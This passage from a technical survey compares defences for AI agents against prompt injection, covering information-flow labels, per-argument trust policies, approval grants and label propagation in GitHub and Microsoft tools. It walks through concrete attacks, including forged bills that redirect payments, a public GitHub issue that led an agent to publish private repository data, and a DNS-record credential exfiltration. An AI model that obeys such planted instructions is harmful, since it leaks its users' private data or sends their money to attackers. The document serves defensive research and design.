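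FIDES permits some of these payments without any endorsement. Garby and colleagues name three banking tasks in which their agent has to endorse text from a file before it can act. Costa and colleagues classify two of the three as tasks FIDES can do under its ordinary policies. FIDES needs no endorsement for these two because the tested policies do not check the labels on arguments. If Alice asks the agent to pay a bill, the decision to pay is trusted, and the account number can come from the quarantined model's reading of the bill. No attack in the FIDES banking tests succeeded with checks on, but the policy would allow a payment to an account number an attacker had put in the file.

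The same gap affects less serious actions. An email can instruct the quarantined model to return an empty summary, and FIDES will send Maria a blank message. Whoever writes the meeting request chooses the time and the participants. In one of the AgentDojo attacks that Costa and colleagues discounted, the injected instruction is to recommend a particular place as gorgeous and worth a visit. No data leaks and no tool runs, but the user may book a trip because of the recommendation. *Adaptive Evaluation* warns that this kind of harm will grow as people act on more text from agents, because checks on tool calls don't prevent it.

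Costa and colleagues suggest showing the user which text is untrusted or blocking that text. A visible label could help Alice when she reads a summary herself. It would help Maria only if the mail system sent the label with the message. Blocking all untrusted text would prevent the agent from summarising outside mail.

FIDES keeps a separate label for each argument, so a policy can set different rules for different arguments. The policy for a payment tool could require the account number to come from Alice or a list of approved suppliers, but accept the invoice reference from the bill. An attacker could then alter the reference but not redirect the money. If the policy also accepted the amount from the bill, the attacker could inflate it.

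## Some designs check the source of each argument

To accept the invoice reference from a bill but not the account number, a payment policy must distinguish arguments by what they do. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) generalize this in a scheme called PACT, described in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*. In their view, an injection becomes dangerous when outside text sets an argument that controls how the agent uses its authority, such as a recipient, a file path or a command.

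### Why one verdict for the whole call fails

Suppose Alice asks her agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to Maria. The email tool takes two arguments, a recipient and a body. The page may contain an injection that gives a different address.

| | Legitimate run | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of the recipient** | Alice's request | The web page |
| **Source of the body** | The web page | The web page |
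| **Combined label** | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| **Correct verdict** | Allow | Block |

Fan and colleagues prove that a "flat" monitor must get one of these runs wrong. Such a monitor gives each tool a single high or low setting. It blocks a call to a high-setting tool if any argument falls below a trust threshold, so all it uses from the arguments is their lowest trust level:

min(trust(recipient), trust(body))

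The web page has the lowest level, so this minimum is the same in both runs. The tool is also the same, so the monitor must return the same verdict. Blocking both emails would stop Alice's summary from being sent, and allowing both would let the attacker choose who receives one. A rule that requires the recipient to come from Alice but accepts a body from any source gives the correct verdict in both runs.

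The proof assumes that the monitor receives only the tool and the combined trust level. A monitor that also looked up the recipient in a staff directory could tell the runs apart. The theorem shows that such pairs of runs exist, but not how common they are.

A more demanding assumption is that the system can identify the true source of each argument. In an ordinary agent loop, the model writes both arguments after reading the page. Costa and colleagues cautiously assume that everything in the context may have influenced everything the model writes. Under that assumption, Maria's address is untrusted too, and separate labels don't help. Either the design must keep the page from influencing the recipient, as FIDES does with variables and CaMeL does with a fixed plan, or the monitor must work out the source afterwards, as PACT tries to do.

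FIDES and CaMeL can both set different requirements for different arguments. Costa and colleagues describe a FIDES policy that requires a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted message, and CaMeL's policies can make the same distinction. Fan and colleagues say that both systems judge whole calls, which is true of FIDES's basic planner and its full trusted-action rule but not of these policies. PACT adds a general way to set the requirements and is meant to apply them without restricting what the planner reads.

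### Roles, sources and certificates

PACT has four trust levels, from highest to lowest: constants from the trusted software, the user's input, tool output and external content. Each tool has a contract that gives every argument one of six roles, and the role determines the minimum trust level for that argument.

| Role | Typical arguments | Default requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Recipient, web address, file path, account | User or higher |
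| Command | Shell command, query that changes data | User or trusted constant, depending on the tool |
| Credential | Password, access key | Trusted constant |
| Content | Message body, summary, report | External content allowed |
| Selector | Record number, search filter | Depends on the tool |
| Control | A setting such as "overwrite" | A cautious default |

Each value carries a list of its sources, a trust level and any checks it still has to pass. When the agent combines values, PACT merges their lists and keeps the lowest trust level. Just before a tool runs, it tests every argument *v*:

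trust(*v*) ≥ required level

sources(*v*) ∩ forbidden sources = ∅

It also confirms that *v* has passed any outstanding checks. The list of sources is useful when a value passes through several tools. A summarising tool may give its output a higher trust level than the web page it summarised, but the page stays on the list, so a contract can still refuse the output. In a controlled test, the share of attacks blocked fell from 100% to 80% when Fan and colleagues stopped carrying sources from one step to the next.

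In a narrow form of endorsement, a trusted procedure can sometimes issue a certificate for a value that fails a test. The certificate lists the failed test, the roles in which the agent may use the value and a maximum trust level. It is not valid for other roles, and the value's original sources stay on record.

PACT drafts the contracts automatically from tools' names and descriptions. To find a value's source, it first looks for an exact match in what the user typed or what a tool returned, then for a recognisable transformation of a known value. It uses a language model for the remaining unclear cases and assigns the lower trust level if the source is still uncertain.

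An exact match shows where a value appears, but not why the model chose it. If Alice's request mentions both Maria and Ben, text on the web page could lead the agent to write to Ben, and his address would still count as coming from Alice. More generally, *Adaptive Evaluation* explains that a monitor that sees only tool inputs and outputs can't observe how the model turned untrusted text into an argument. It is not yet known whether a monitor can track this without access to the model's internal workings.

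Chinaei points out that tracking each field of incoming data separately gains nothing if every field inherits the trust level of the tool that returned it, so someone has to set a trust level for each field.

### Results on 17 scenarios and AgentDojo

Fan and colleagues first tested the rule on 17 scenarios, giving the monitor the correct source of every value. PACT allowed all nine legitimate calls and blocked all eight attacks. The team also tested simplified versions of CaMeL and FIDES that they had written themselves. The CaMeL version blocked every attack but also six legitimate calls, while the FIDES version blocked three legitimate calls and missed five attacks. The team had also built the scenarios around the distinction that PACT makes, so the results show that the rule works as intended, but not that it beats the real CaMeL or FIDES.

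PACT was then tested on AgentDojo with automatic contracts, using five models, 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Each cell in the table below gives utility without attacks, followed by the attack success rate.

| Model | No defence | FIDES | CaMeL | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6% / 7.4% | 19.6% / 11.1% | 11.3% / 0% | 18.6% / 0% |
| Qwen-plus | 60.8% / 11.1% | 59.8% / 14.8% | 29.9% / 0% | 45.4% / 0% |
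| Qwen-max | 46.4% / 3.7% | 50.5% / 3.7% | 29.9% / 0% | 38.1% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% / 3.7% | 48.5% / 3.7% | 28.9% / 0% | 42.3% / 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% / 11.1% | 55.7% / 11.1% | 30.9% / 0% | 46.4% / 0% |

The figures for PACT on the first two models are uncertain because the paper's text gives a success rate of 3.7% for both, but its table implies zero.

With 27 goals, one successful attack amounts to 3.7%. The security results rest on very few cases, because only one to three attacks succeeded against each undefended agent. The FIDES column also represents FIDES poorly, since it shows at least as many successful attacks as no defence, whereas Costa and colleagues found none with their policies on. Tests on newer models would be even less informative, since *APPA* reports that GPT-5.6 Luna followed none of AgentDojo's injections in 160 undefended runs.

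PACT completed 7 to 16 percentage points more tasks than CaMeL on every model, and 2 to 15 points fewer than the undefended agent. The benefit of roles is less clear. In one AgentDojo test, a uniform rule that accepted external content in every argument matched PACT's utility of 18.6% and let through two attacks, compared with one for PACT. Requiring user-level trust for every argument blocked all the attacks but reduced utility to 14.4%.

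Fan and colleagues also ran PACT for seven days on 280 calls. It blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 legitimate calls. Setting up the contracts took 75 minutes.

### Is the model's reasoning the remaining bottleneck?

In the paper's full title, Fan and colleagues write that PACT "isolates the LLM reasoning bottleneck", meaning that once the rule for checking arguments is right, the remaining errors come from working out each argument's role and each value's source. On 20 real tools, their software correctly identified 87.1% of roles and 77.4% of sources.

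Labelling errors can reduce security or utility. When the researchers deliberately labelled every target as content, PACT blocked only 40% of attacks. When they labelled all content as targets, utility fell to 40%. They consider giving a tool's output too much trust the most serious remaining error, because none of PACT's other checks compensates for it.

But the AgentDojo results don't show that these errors explain most of the failed tasks. With Qwen-max, the agent failed 53.6% of tasks without a defense, and PACT added 8.3 points. With GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 40.2% and 13.4 points. Some of the additional failures may be refusals that PACT's rules require, such as refusing a payment to an account number found in a file. Running AgentDojo again with the correct roles and sources supplied would separate these refusals from failures caused by the errors, but Fan and colleagues supplied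 them only in their controlled tests.

"Reasoning" is also an imprecise name for the problem, because fixed rules assign many of the roles and sources without a language model. The results support the more modest conclusion that PACT depends heavily on accurate labels.

### Invoices

Paying an invoice is a hard case because the account number and amount are supposed to come from the outside document. PACT's default rules classify the account number as a target, which must come from Alice, so PACT blocks the payment unless she types the number herself.

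The default rules don't cover amounts, so a company must either accept whatever amount is on the bill or make Alice type it, in which case the agent saves her little work.

A certificate could solve part of this. A trusted procedure might look up the account number in a register of approved suppliers and certify it for the payment. Fan and colleagues don't describe such a procedure, and their tests don't measure how well certificates work, because PACT reached 100% utility without them. Chinaei considers it an open problem to raise a value's trust safely, since the procedure must be outside the language model's control and resist manipulation.

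*NOMOS* (2026) turns a company's written policies into checks on tool calls. One rule allows a payment only if the user named the recipient or the recipient appears in the account's transaction history. This blocks the payment in an AgentDojo attack where a fake bill tells the agent to send money to an unknown account. The agent can still pay a regular supplier, but it can't pay a new one unless the user names it. The rule ignores the amount, so an inflated bill from a known supplier would pass. If the history includes incoming payments, a stranger could also get onto it by sending the user a small sum.

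*Environment Steering* (2026) allows payment to a new supplier. Its example policy requires that the account number appear in a bill the agent fetched and that the fetched text not be an injection. Checking the second condition requires a judgement about the text, so the attacker's wording may again affect the outcome. A forged bill that gives the agent no instructions could satisfy both conditions.

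None of these rules can detect a forged bill that names an acceptable account. Garby and colleagues, whose system had the same limit, note that CaMeL's designers excluded payments directed by a document from the attacks they set out to stop. A company needs independent evidence to check the bill against, such as a purchase order that fixes the amount or a supplier record that predates the bill.

### APPA offers ways to continue after a block

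An agent may keep retrying or give up when its call is blocked. If labels caused the block, reading more data can't clear it, because reading never makes the context label less restrictive. *APPA* calls its approach recoverable information-flow control. When the system blocks a call, it searches the company's registered exceptions and procedures and gives the agent a list of permitted ways to continue.

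| Way to continue | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a missing step | Log legal clearance before sending contract terms | The call meets the requirement |
| Get approval for one call | A manager approves a refund | That exact call may run, but the labels stay the same |
| Transform the data | Remove personal details from a staff record | The cleaned copy gets its own label |
| Read in a separate branch | Extract a ticket number and severity from a public web page | The main agent never reads the page |

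A branch is a temporary copy of the agent that starts with the same history and label. In the support example, the branch reads the public page and becomes untrusted. It may return only fields whose format the main agent fixed beforehand, such as a whole number or one item from a list, and the application discards everything else. The main agent can still write to internal databases if the company has decided to trust those fields. The values in them may be false, as with FIDES's restricted answers. Discarding the branch doesn't undo anything it did, such as sending an email.

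*APPA* checks both the current label and the label that a call would produce. One tool in its tests reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. A check on the current label alone would allow the call, because the agent hasn't read the ledger yet. *APPA* adds the ledger's label first and blocks the call before the ledger is emailed.

For a payment, the useful option is to approve a single call. In one test task, the agent reads a wire transfer request and can record it in the finance system only after an outside authority approves the exact call, including the account number and amount. The approval can't be reused. The authority may be a fixed rule, a person or another model, but it still needs a way to check that the account is right.

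The tests used GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. On 20 company workflows, *APPA* completed 87–91% of tasks. With enforcement off, the same agent completed about as many, but 30–38% of attacks succeeded. With Luna, task completion fell from 88% to 56.5% without branches and to 35% when the agent couldn't use the listed remedies. Attacks still failed in both cases, so the branches and remedies preserved useful work without weakening the protection.

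The designers built those 20 workflows to exercise *APPA*'s features. On AgentThreatBench, a benchmark by other researchers, *APPA* completed 64–77% of tasks, compared with 83–98% for an unprotected agent. It beat two FIDES configurations by a wide margin on the company workflows, but the FIDES policies lacked rules that the tasks required, such as limits on exact recipients.

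## GitHub and Microsoft carry labels between products

In May 2025 two researchers at Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, showed how a stranger could make a coding agent publish data from its user's private projects. A year later Microsoft used the attack to explain how one product could pass labels to another. GitHub's tools would attach the labels, and the agent's software would check them.

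### A public issue that exposed private data

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes the demonstration. The test user had a Pacman game in a public repository (a project's store of code and documents) and several private repositories. Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, connected to the account through GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common interface between agents and tools. An MCP server offers tools, and a client such as Claude Desktop runs the agent that calls them.

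1. The attacker filed an issue, which is a bug report or request that anyone can post on a public repository. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, quotes its text, which praised the project, complained that its author was not widely recognised, and asked the reader to go through all the author's repositories and add a chapter.
2. The user asked the agent to look at the open issues.
3. The agent read the attacker's issue and then the private repositories.
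4. The agent opened a pull request, a proposed change that anyone could read, on the public repository. It contained the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

The user-to-agent chain was valid throughout. The user had delegated the task to this agent and had permission to access the private repositories. But in the agent-to-data chain, the decision to read those repositories came from a stranger's issue, and the agent posted their contents on a public page.

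Invariant Labs stresses that the server's code had no flaw, so GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server alone. GitHub later added partial protections. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its server would block calls exposing secrets such as passwords in public repositories, though this would probably have missed a salary. In December, GitHub (2025) announced a "Lockdown mode" that restricts content from untrusted contributors in public repositories. This mode could have kept the issue away from the agent, but an agent that sorts bug reports from the public needs to read such content.

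Invariant Labs proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session and published the rule for its own product, Guardrails. The rule blocks the attack without labels, but it also blocks ordinary work across two repositories, such as changing a shared library and the program that uses it.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Rittenhouse and Johnson later gave the same advice. GitHub's server provides all three through one connection. Willison added that vendors usually respond to such attacks by closing the specific channel the data left through, which doesn't protect users who combine tools from different vendors.

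Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes something or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should run only under supervision, such as human approval. Property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it includes changes that send no data out. Alice's mail assistant would satisfy the rule if it sent mail only to trusted recipients or after Alice checked the draft.

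Both rules concern what an agent is able to do. A coding agent connected to GitHub's server would need supervision even if it only sorted public bug reports in a session. Meta allows some flexibility, since an agent may browse the web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. A context label is more precise because it records what the agent has read.

### How GitHub's labels reach the agent

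In June 2026, Microsoft described an integration it built with GitHub that labels the GitHub server's results. The documentation for the server's label code, pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), gives the labeling rules as of version 1.0.5, from May.

| What the agent reads | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| File in a public repository | Untrusted | Public |
| File in a private repository | Trusted | Private |
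| Issues in a public repository | Untrusted | Public |
| Issues in a private repository | Untrusted | Private |
| Search results from several repositories | Untrusted | Private if any of the repositories is private |

Microsoft's article differs on one row, where it describes issues in private repositories as trusted. Later versions of GitHub's software don't include this package in the same place, so the rule may have changed between May and June.

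The client keeps the context label. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a command window, updates the label after every tool result and attaches it to the next tool call. This is how the label would change during the Invariant Labs attack:

| Event | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|
| The user asks about open issues | Trusted, public |
| The agent reads the public issues | Untrusted, public |
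| The agent reads a private repository | Untrusted, private |
| The agent tries to open a public pull request | Policy stops the call |

The policy forbids an agent from posting publicly when its context is both untrusted and private. An agent that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, can finish without interruption. But if the agent has read nothing private, this rule alone wouldn't stop an issue containing injected instructions from making it post a false comment or propose harmful code.

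The labels travel in a metadata field that MCP already provides for extra information, so clients that don't understand labels can ignore them. This simplified version of Microsoft's example shows a request to post in a channel on Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat service:

```json
{
  "name": "SendMessageToChannel",
  "arguments": {
    "channelId": "launch-team",
    "content": "We will announce the new model on Friday"
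  },
  "_meta": {
    "com.github.ifc/labels": {
      "$": { "integrity": "untrusted", "confidentiality": "public" },
      "$.arguments.content": {
        "integrity": "trusted",
        "confidentiality": ["alice", "ben"]
      }
    }
  }
}
```

`$` stands for the whole call, and `$.arguments.content` stands for the message text. A label covers everything nested under its item, unless a nested item has its own label. Here the context is untrusted, but the text is trusted and only Alice and Ben may read it. This could happen if the agent inserted the text from a variable without the planner reading it, as in FIDES. Copilot CLI attaches only the label for the whole call.

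### The Teams policy, line by line

An MCP server can publish a policy for each of its tools in the same kind of metadata field. Microsoft's prototype uses Rego, a language for writing policies. Its sample policy for the Teams tool works as follows:

1. The default decision is to deny the call.
2. Three short definitions set out the possible decisions (allow, deny and ask), each with a message.
3. `context_trusted` is true if the integrity label on the whole call is "trusted".
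4. `content_readers` lists the people who may read the message text, according to its label.
5. `members` lists the people in the channel. The policy gets the list by calling a read-only tool on the Teams server.
6. `target_user_ids` and `allowed_user_ids` turn the members and the permitted readers into two sets of user IDs.
7. `missing` is the set of members who would receive the text but may not read it.
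8. `msg` is a warning that lists the IDs of those members.
9. If the context is trusted, the decision is to allow the call.
10. Otherwise, if `missing` is empty, the decision is also to allow it.
11. Otherwise, if `missing` has zero or more members, the decision is to ask the user, with the warning from line 8.
12. Otherwise, the decision is to deny the call.

Line 7 is a subtraction of sets:

missing = members(channel) − readers(text)

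In the example, the context is untrusted, so the policy moves on to line 10. If only Alice and Ben are in the channel, `missing` is empty and the message goes out. If Chloe is there too, `missing` is {Chloe} and the user has to decide.

Line 12 appears to have no effect, because a set always has zero or more members and line 11 therefore catches every remaining case. As a result, the policy never refuses a leak outright. A failed lookup at line 5 could be worse, because in Rego a set built from a list that doesn't exist is normally empty. `missing` would then be empty too, and line 10 would allow the message unless the software treated the failed lookup as an error.

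Line 9 implements robust declassification: as in FIDES, sharing from a trusted context counts as intended by the user.

### Priya's sales figures and Marco's question

Microsoft's second example has no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with his unanswered email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has also written and is curious about them. The agent reads both emails and drafts a reply to Marco:

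readers(Priya's email) = {Alex, Priya}

readers(Marco's email) = {Alex, Marco}

readers(reply) = {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco isn't in the final set, so the agent can't send him the reply without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco, her email's readers would have been {Alex, Priya, Marco}. The intersection would then have been {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could have sent him the reply without asking.

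The same calculation blocks harmless replies. Priya isn't in {Alex} either, so the agent needs approval to thank her for the figures. It also needs approval to tell Marco that the figures aren't ready, because the label depends on what the agent has read, not on what the reply says. Handling each email in a fresh run would avoid this, because a run that had read only Marco's email would have the readers {Alex, Marco}.

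The example also conflicts with the Teams policy. Priya and Marco seem to be colleagues, and a company might well label their mail as trusted. A mail policy copied from the Teams policy would then stop at line 9 and let the agent send Marco the sales figures. To prevent this leak, the company has to label the mail untrusted or also check the readers when the context is trusted.

### What the companies shipped

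| Product | What it offers | Status and limits |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP server | Labels on tool results | Off unless the user adds a setting; one label for each result |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | A context label and built-in policies for some GitHub tools | Experimental, behind a feature flag; no support for other servers |
| Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents | Labels, policy checks, variables and a quarantined model | Experimental; in the core Python package from version 1.3.0 |
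| Labelling gateway | Labels and Rego policies for servers that have none | Open-source prototype; a developer has to set up each tool |

The Agent Framework release came first, in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates it with an agent that sorts GitHub issues. A malicious issue contains instructions to read `.env`, a file that often contains passwords, and post its contents as a comment. The agent is allowed to read the file, but this makes its context private. The comment tool can be used only in a public context, so the framework blocks the post.

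By default, the framework blocks a call that breaks a policy. A developer can have it ask the user instead, or turn enforcement off and only track labels. Microsoft recommends starting with a dry run to find out how much legitimate work the policies would block. A June copy of the documentation describes the feature as Python-only, with a version for .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, still to come.

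There appears to have been no public announcement since June that the Agent Framework feature or Copilot CLI's labels are no longer experimental. In the MCP revision published on 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), every request carries its own protocol version and client details in the metadata field, and the protocol no longer maintains a session between client and server. This suits a design in which the client keeps the context label and sends it with each call.

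MCP still has no agreed standard for labels. In March, Model Context Protocol (2026) listed five open proposals for new tool annotations and related features, including one by GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity. It still listed that proposal as a draft in July. Microsoft plans to work with the MCP community on a proposal for labels and policies. Until the community agrees on a standard, a client and a server from different companies may be unable to process each other's labels.

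### Private repositories, dishonest servers and missing labels

GitHub's label code treats files in private repositories as trusted because only collaborators can change them. But collaborators copy in outside code, paste customers' emails into documents and sometimes lose control of their accounts. An injection that arrives this way gets a trusted label, and a policy like the one for Teams would then let the agent follow it and send private data anywhere. Labelling every private file untrusted would be safer, but the agent would need approval for much more of its work.

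"Private" is also a broad category, since a private repository may have two readers or two thousand. GitHub's server sends a single "private" marker, and the client has to look up who the readers are when data is about to leave. For a related product that runs automated workflows, GitHub replaced a general secrecy tag with a separate label for each private repository, so a policy can stop data from moving between them.

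The client has to rely on the server's labels and policies. A malicious or compromised server could label an attacker's text as trusted, or publish a policy that always allows its own tools to run. A standard label format doesn't verify the labels. A company therefore has to decide which servers' labels its agents will accept, and treat results from all other servers as untrusted.

Microsoft also suggests using the short descriptions that many MCP tools already have. A policy could always allow a tool described as read-only and limited to a closed system, and require review for one described as destructive. This would save developers from writing a policy for every tool, but the server writes those descriptions too. If a tool sends data out but the server describes it as read-only and closed, the policy will allow every call to it.

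Microsoft gives two different defaults for unlabeled tools in Agent Framework. According to its May announcement, the framework treats their output as trusted and public. According to the documentation, the default is untrusted and public, so a forgotten tool "fails closed rather than open". That is true only for integrity. If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads salaries, the framework will treat the salaries as public, and the limit on the comment tool won't stop the agent from posting them. A company can change both defaults, and "private" would be the safer choice for any tool that reads internal data.

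### Approving requests by habit

Claude Desktop normally asks the user to confirm each tool call, so the user in the Invariant Labs demonstration could have stopped the attack. Invariant Labs says that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* presents this as the researchers' suspicion, and neither account gives a figure. Meta says its Rule of Two can also fail when a user blindly confirms a warning.

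Microsoft argues that constantly asking users for approval "scales poorly, erodes vigilance" and removes the autonomy that makes agents useful. Labels should reduce the number of approval requests, as they did in Kolluri and colleagues' tests. But if Alice approves the remaining requests without reading them, requiring her approval protects her no better than allowing those actions automatically.

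The approval requests still give the user too little information. The warning in the sample Teams policy lists user IDs, long strings of letters and digits, so Alice couldn't tell that Chloe was the problem. Agent Framework's request gives the tool's name and the label that caused the block. Microsoft calls these approvals coarse and has asked developers for ideas on how to explain them better.

Some products are moving away from frequent user approval. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, notes that Anthropic has made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code, its coding agent, on several subscription plans. In July 2026, GitHub restricted an automatic version of Copilot CLI's "allow all" command to the product's experimental mode. When people review fewer calls, companies depend more on policies that can block calls automatically.

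### FlowSeal uses existing ownership records

Companies already record who sent an email and who may open a document. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim et al., 2026) tested whether labels taken from such records could stop an assistant from revealing private information. Its system, FlowSeal, labels sensitive records with their owner and permitted readers. Code outside the model intercepts every call that writes or shares something. It allows calls to trusted recipients and blocks calls to blacklisted ones. If the recipient is unknown, a separate language model compares the proposed text with the protected records and returns only "safe" or "blocked".

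The attacks were ordinary requests, without injected instructions. In the running example, Jane's agent holds details of Mark's mental health, and his ex-wife Emily wants them. In the first attack, she asks the agent to fill in its section of a shared page. In the second, she lists true and invented facts about Mark and asks the agent to delete the false ones, leaving only the true ones. In the third, the agent gets an email requesting only the reply "completed", while the request to write down the details is on a shared page.

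Shim and colleagues ran 105 scenarios three times each, using DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent. For comparison, they used a detailed prompt telling the agent to check identities and obtain consent. The table shows the share of sensitive items that leaked.

| Attack | Prompt alone | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Delete the wrong facts | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Split the request between two channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

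FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 44.7% for this prompt and 75.9% for a simpler one. The simpler prompt leaked less than this one in all three new attacks, but still far more than FlowSeal. On live Gmail and Notion accounts connected through MCP, the second attack leaked 34.7% of items against another model-based defence and none against FlowSeal. That smaller test counted only facts that appeared word for word.

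The researchers also changed one part of FlowSeal at a time and repeated the shared-page attack:

| Version | Items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full FlowSeal | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| No guidance to the agent about the checks | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| No interception of tool calls | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Text checker always answers "safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Text checker always answers "blocked" | 1.3% | 0% |

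The setup in the last row comes closest to using ownership labels alone. It stopped nearly all the leaks but completed no harmless tasks, because every recipient in the benchmark was unknown and the data owners ignored requests for consent. FlowSeal's usefulness therefore depends on a language model's judgement of the text. The code guarantees that the check runs, but the model's verdict can vary with wording, and Shim and colleagues report that paraphrases sometimes get past the check.

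The tests don't cover prompt injection, so they don't show how FlowSeal would handle the GitHub issue. They also don't compare FlowSeal with FIDES. In Microsoft's implementation of FIDES, ordinary code checks the labels before a tool runs, although Shim and colleagues write that FIDES leaves enforcement to the language model.

FlowSeal also withheld data when sharing was legitimate. In a separate test, the data owner would consent whenever the agent asked. FlowSeal delivered 32.7% of the requested items, while four other defences delivered 61.0% to 85.6%. FlowSeal delivered less mainly because its agent asked for consent less often.

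## AGATE checks authorization and data origin together

A delegated token can show that Alice's assistant may send mail, and a label can show that a stranger supplied the address. A policy engine needs both facts to allow Alice's summary and block the stranger's message. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that checks whether someone with authority permitted a tool call and whether the data in the call may go to its destination. Ordinary code makes both decisions, without a language model.

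The gate sits in the agent's harness, the application that runs the model's tool calls. The team connected it to DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode and OpenClaw. In the tests, the gate could block calls only on DeepSeek Harness. On the other two, it only recorded its findings.

### Who can grant permission

AGATE accepts authority from two sources. One is the operator's declaration, which lists allowed and forbidden tools, protected files, trusted destinations and any permissions granted in advance. The other is an approval event, which the harness issues when a person approves a particular call.

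In AGATE, text cannot grant permission. If a file contains a statement that the user approved all future refunds, AGATE treats the statement as data. It does the same with model output stating that a call is approved.

A company can also turn off user approvals, so employees cannot approve anything the operator has not already permitted. This doesn't help someone who runs a personal agent, because the user and the operator are the same person.

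### Records that outlast a single call

AGATE keeps three records between calls.

| Record | What it holds | What a check of single calls would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | The approved call, its expiry time and its remaining uses | An old approval used again |
| Sources | Paths and text fragments that the agent has read or written | Data read in one step and sent out in a later one |
| Effects | The targets of recent calls | The same operation repeated with different content |

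A user's approval covers a call *q* only if all of these conditions hold:

digest(*q*) = digest(approved call)

session(*q*) = approved session

time ≤ expiry, and remaining uses > 0

The digest is a short code computed from the tool and its exact arguments, so the approval doesn't work if the recipient changes. By default, an approval lasts 30 minutes and covers three uses, but the operator can change both limits. AGATE deducts a use once the call has passed every check, just before the tool runs. Permissions granted in advance can also limit the total amount, so an agent can't exceed the limit by splitting one large refund into many small ones.

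These limits apply to each grant separately. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that two agents with separate allowances can each buy an item when the task called for only one. A shared reservation would prevent the second purchase.

Lost replies can also lead to duplicate actions. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who approves one $500 transfer. The transfer succeeds, but the confirmation never reaches the agent, so the agent requests it again. A server that records only the first token may issue a second, allowing the money to be sent twice. In 10,152 test runs with uncertain outcomes, agents proposed an equivalent call again 39.8% of the time. The rate was 58% when the confirmation was lost.

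Xu and colleagues solve this by keeping a permanent record of the approval, whichever token represents it. Every retry carries the same key, so the bank can recognise a duplicate. AGATE does not guarantee this, because it deducts the use before the outcome of the call is known. Its effects record should catch many repeats, since a second call to the same target needs new approval, but the record covers only one session and nominally holds only 128 entries.

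Limiting repeated calls doesn't replace checking authority. In 282 test workflows, Xu and colleagues found that an authority check alone stopped every unauthorised first call but none of the repeats, while their usage record alone stopped every repeat but none of the unauthorised first calls. The authority check also needs accurate information about where text came from. When the researchers deliberately marked outside text as coming from the user, 9,020 of 9,584 security tests ended in an unsafe call.

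### A credential hidden in a DNS record

*STAC* (2025) describes attacks in which every tool call looks harmless but the sequence does damage. Zhang and colleagues give an example based on a real vulnerability, using the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory of names and addresses:

1. The agent opens a maintenance guide that tells it to put a "deployment check" value in a DNS record.
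2. It reads the value from a local file called `checksum.txt`. The value is really a server credential.
3. It updates the DNS record with a name that contains the value. Whoever controls that domain can now read the credential.

An agent that maintains servers may well have permission to read local files and update DNS records. If the operator allows both tools, nothing in the grants record blocks the DNS update. Nothing in the effects record blocks it either, because this is the first update. None of the patterns in AGATE's short list of forbidden commands matches.

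AGATE detects the attack using the sources record. At step 2, it stores the file's path and hashes of 12-character pieces of the file's text. At step 3, it finds the same pieces in the DNS name and can block the call because the destination is outside the trusted domains.

This block follows from AGATE's design and is not a test result. Zhang and colleagues ran the attack without AGATE, using a made-up credential and a simulated DNS tool, and the agents on both DeepSeek Harness and OpenCode put the credential in the tool call. The match depends on the agent copying the credential exactly. The design includes decoding common formats such as base64, but the reported tests didn't cover that.

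### The 153 attack records

Zhang and colleagues collected 153 records of attacks they tried on agents. They based many of the attacks on public incident reports and used made-up data and simulated tools for the business actions.

| Batch | Records | How the team made them | What the agents did without AGATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents and studies | 76 | 29 earlier attacks and 47 direct instructions | 40 of the 47 instructions led to a tool call |
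| Delivery tests, attack visible | 23 | The text contained the attack's story | Attack carried out in 12 of 46 runs, refused in 24 |
| Delivery tests, attack disguised | 26 | Routine wording, with the attack built into the files | Attack carried out in 23 of 52 runs, refused in 9 |
| Coverage tests | 28 | Further attacks chosen to widen the collection | 14 of the 28 came from 20 candidates, picked because they had worked at least once |

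The 153 records show how agents behaved under attack, including when they refused, rather than attacks that AGATE blocked. They overstate how often attacks work, because the team left out six candidates that had failed. Agents refused disguised attacks less often than visible ones, but the two batches used different tasks, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

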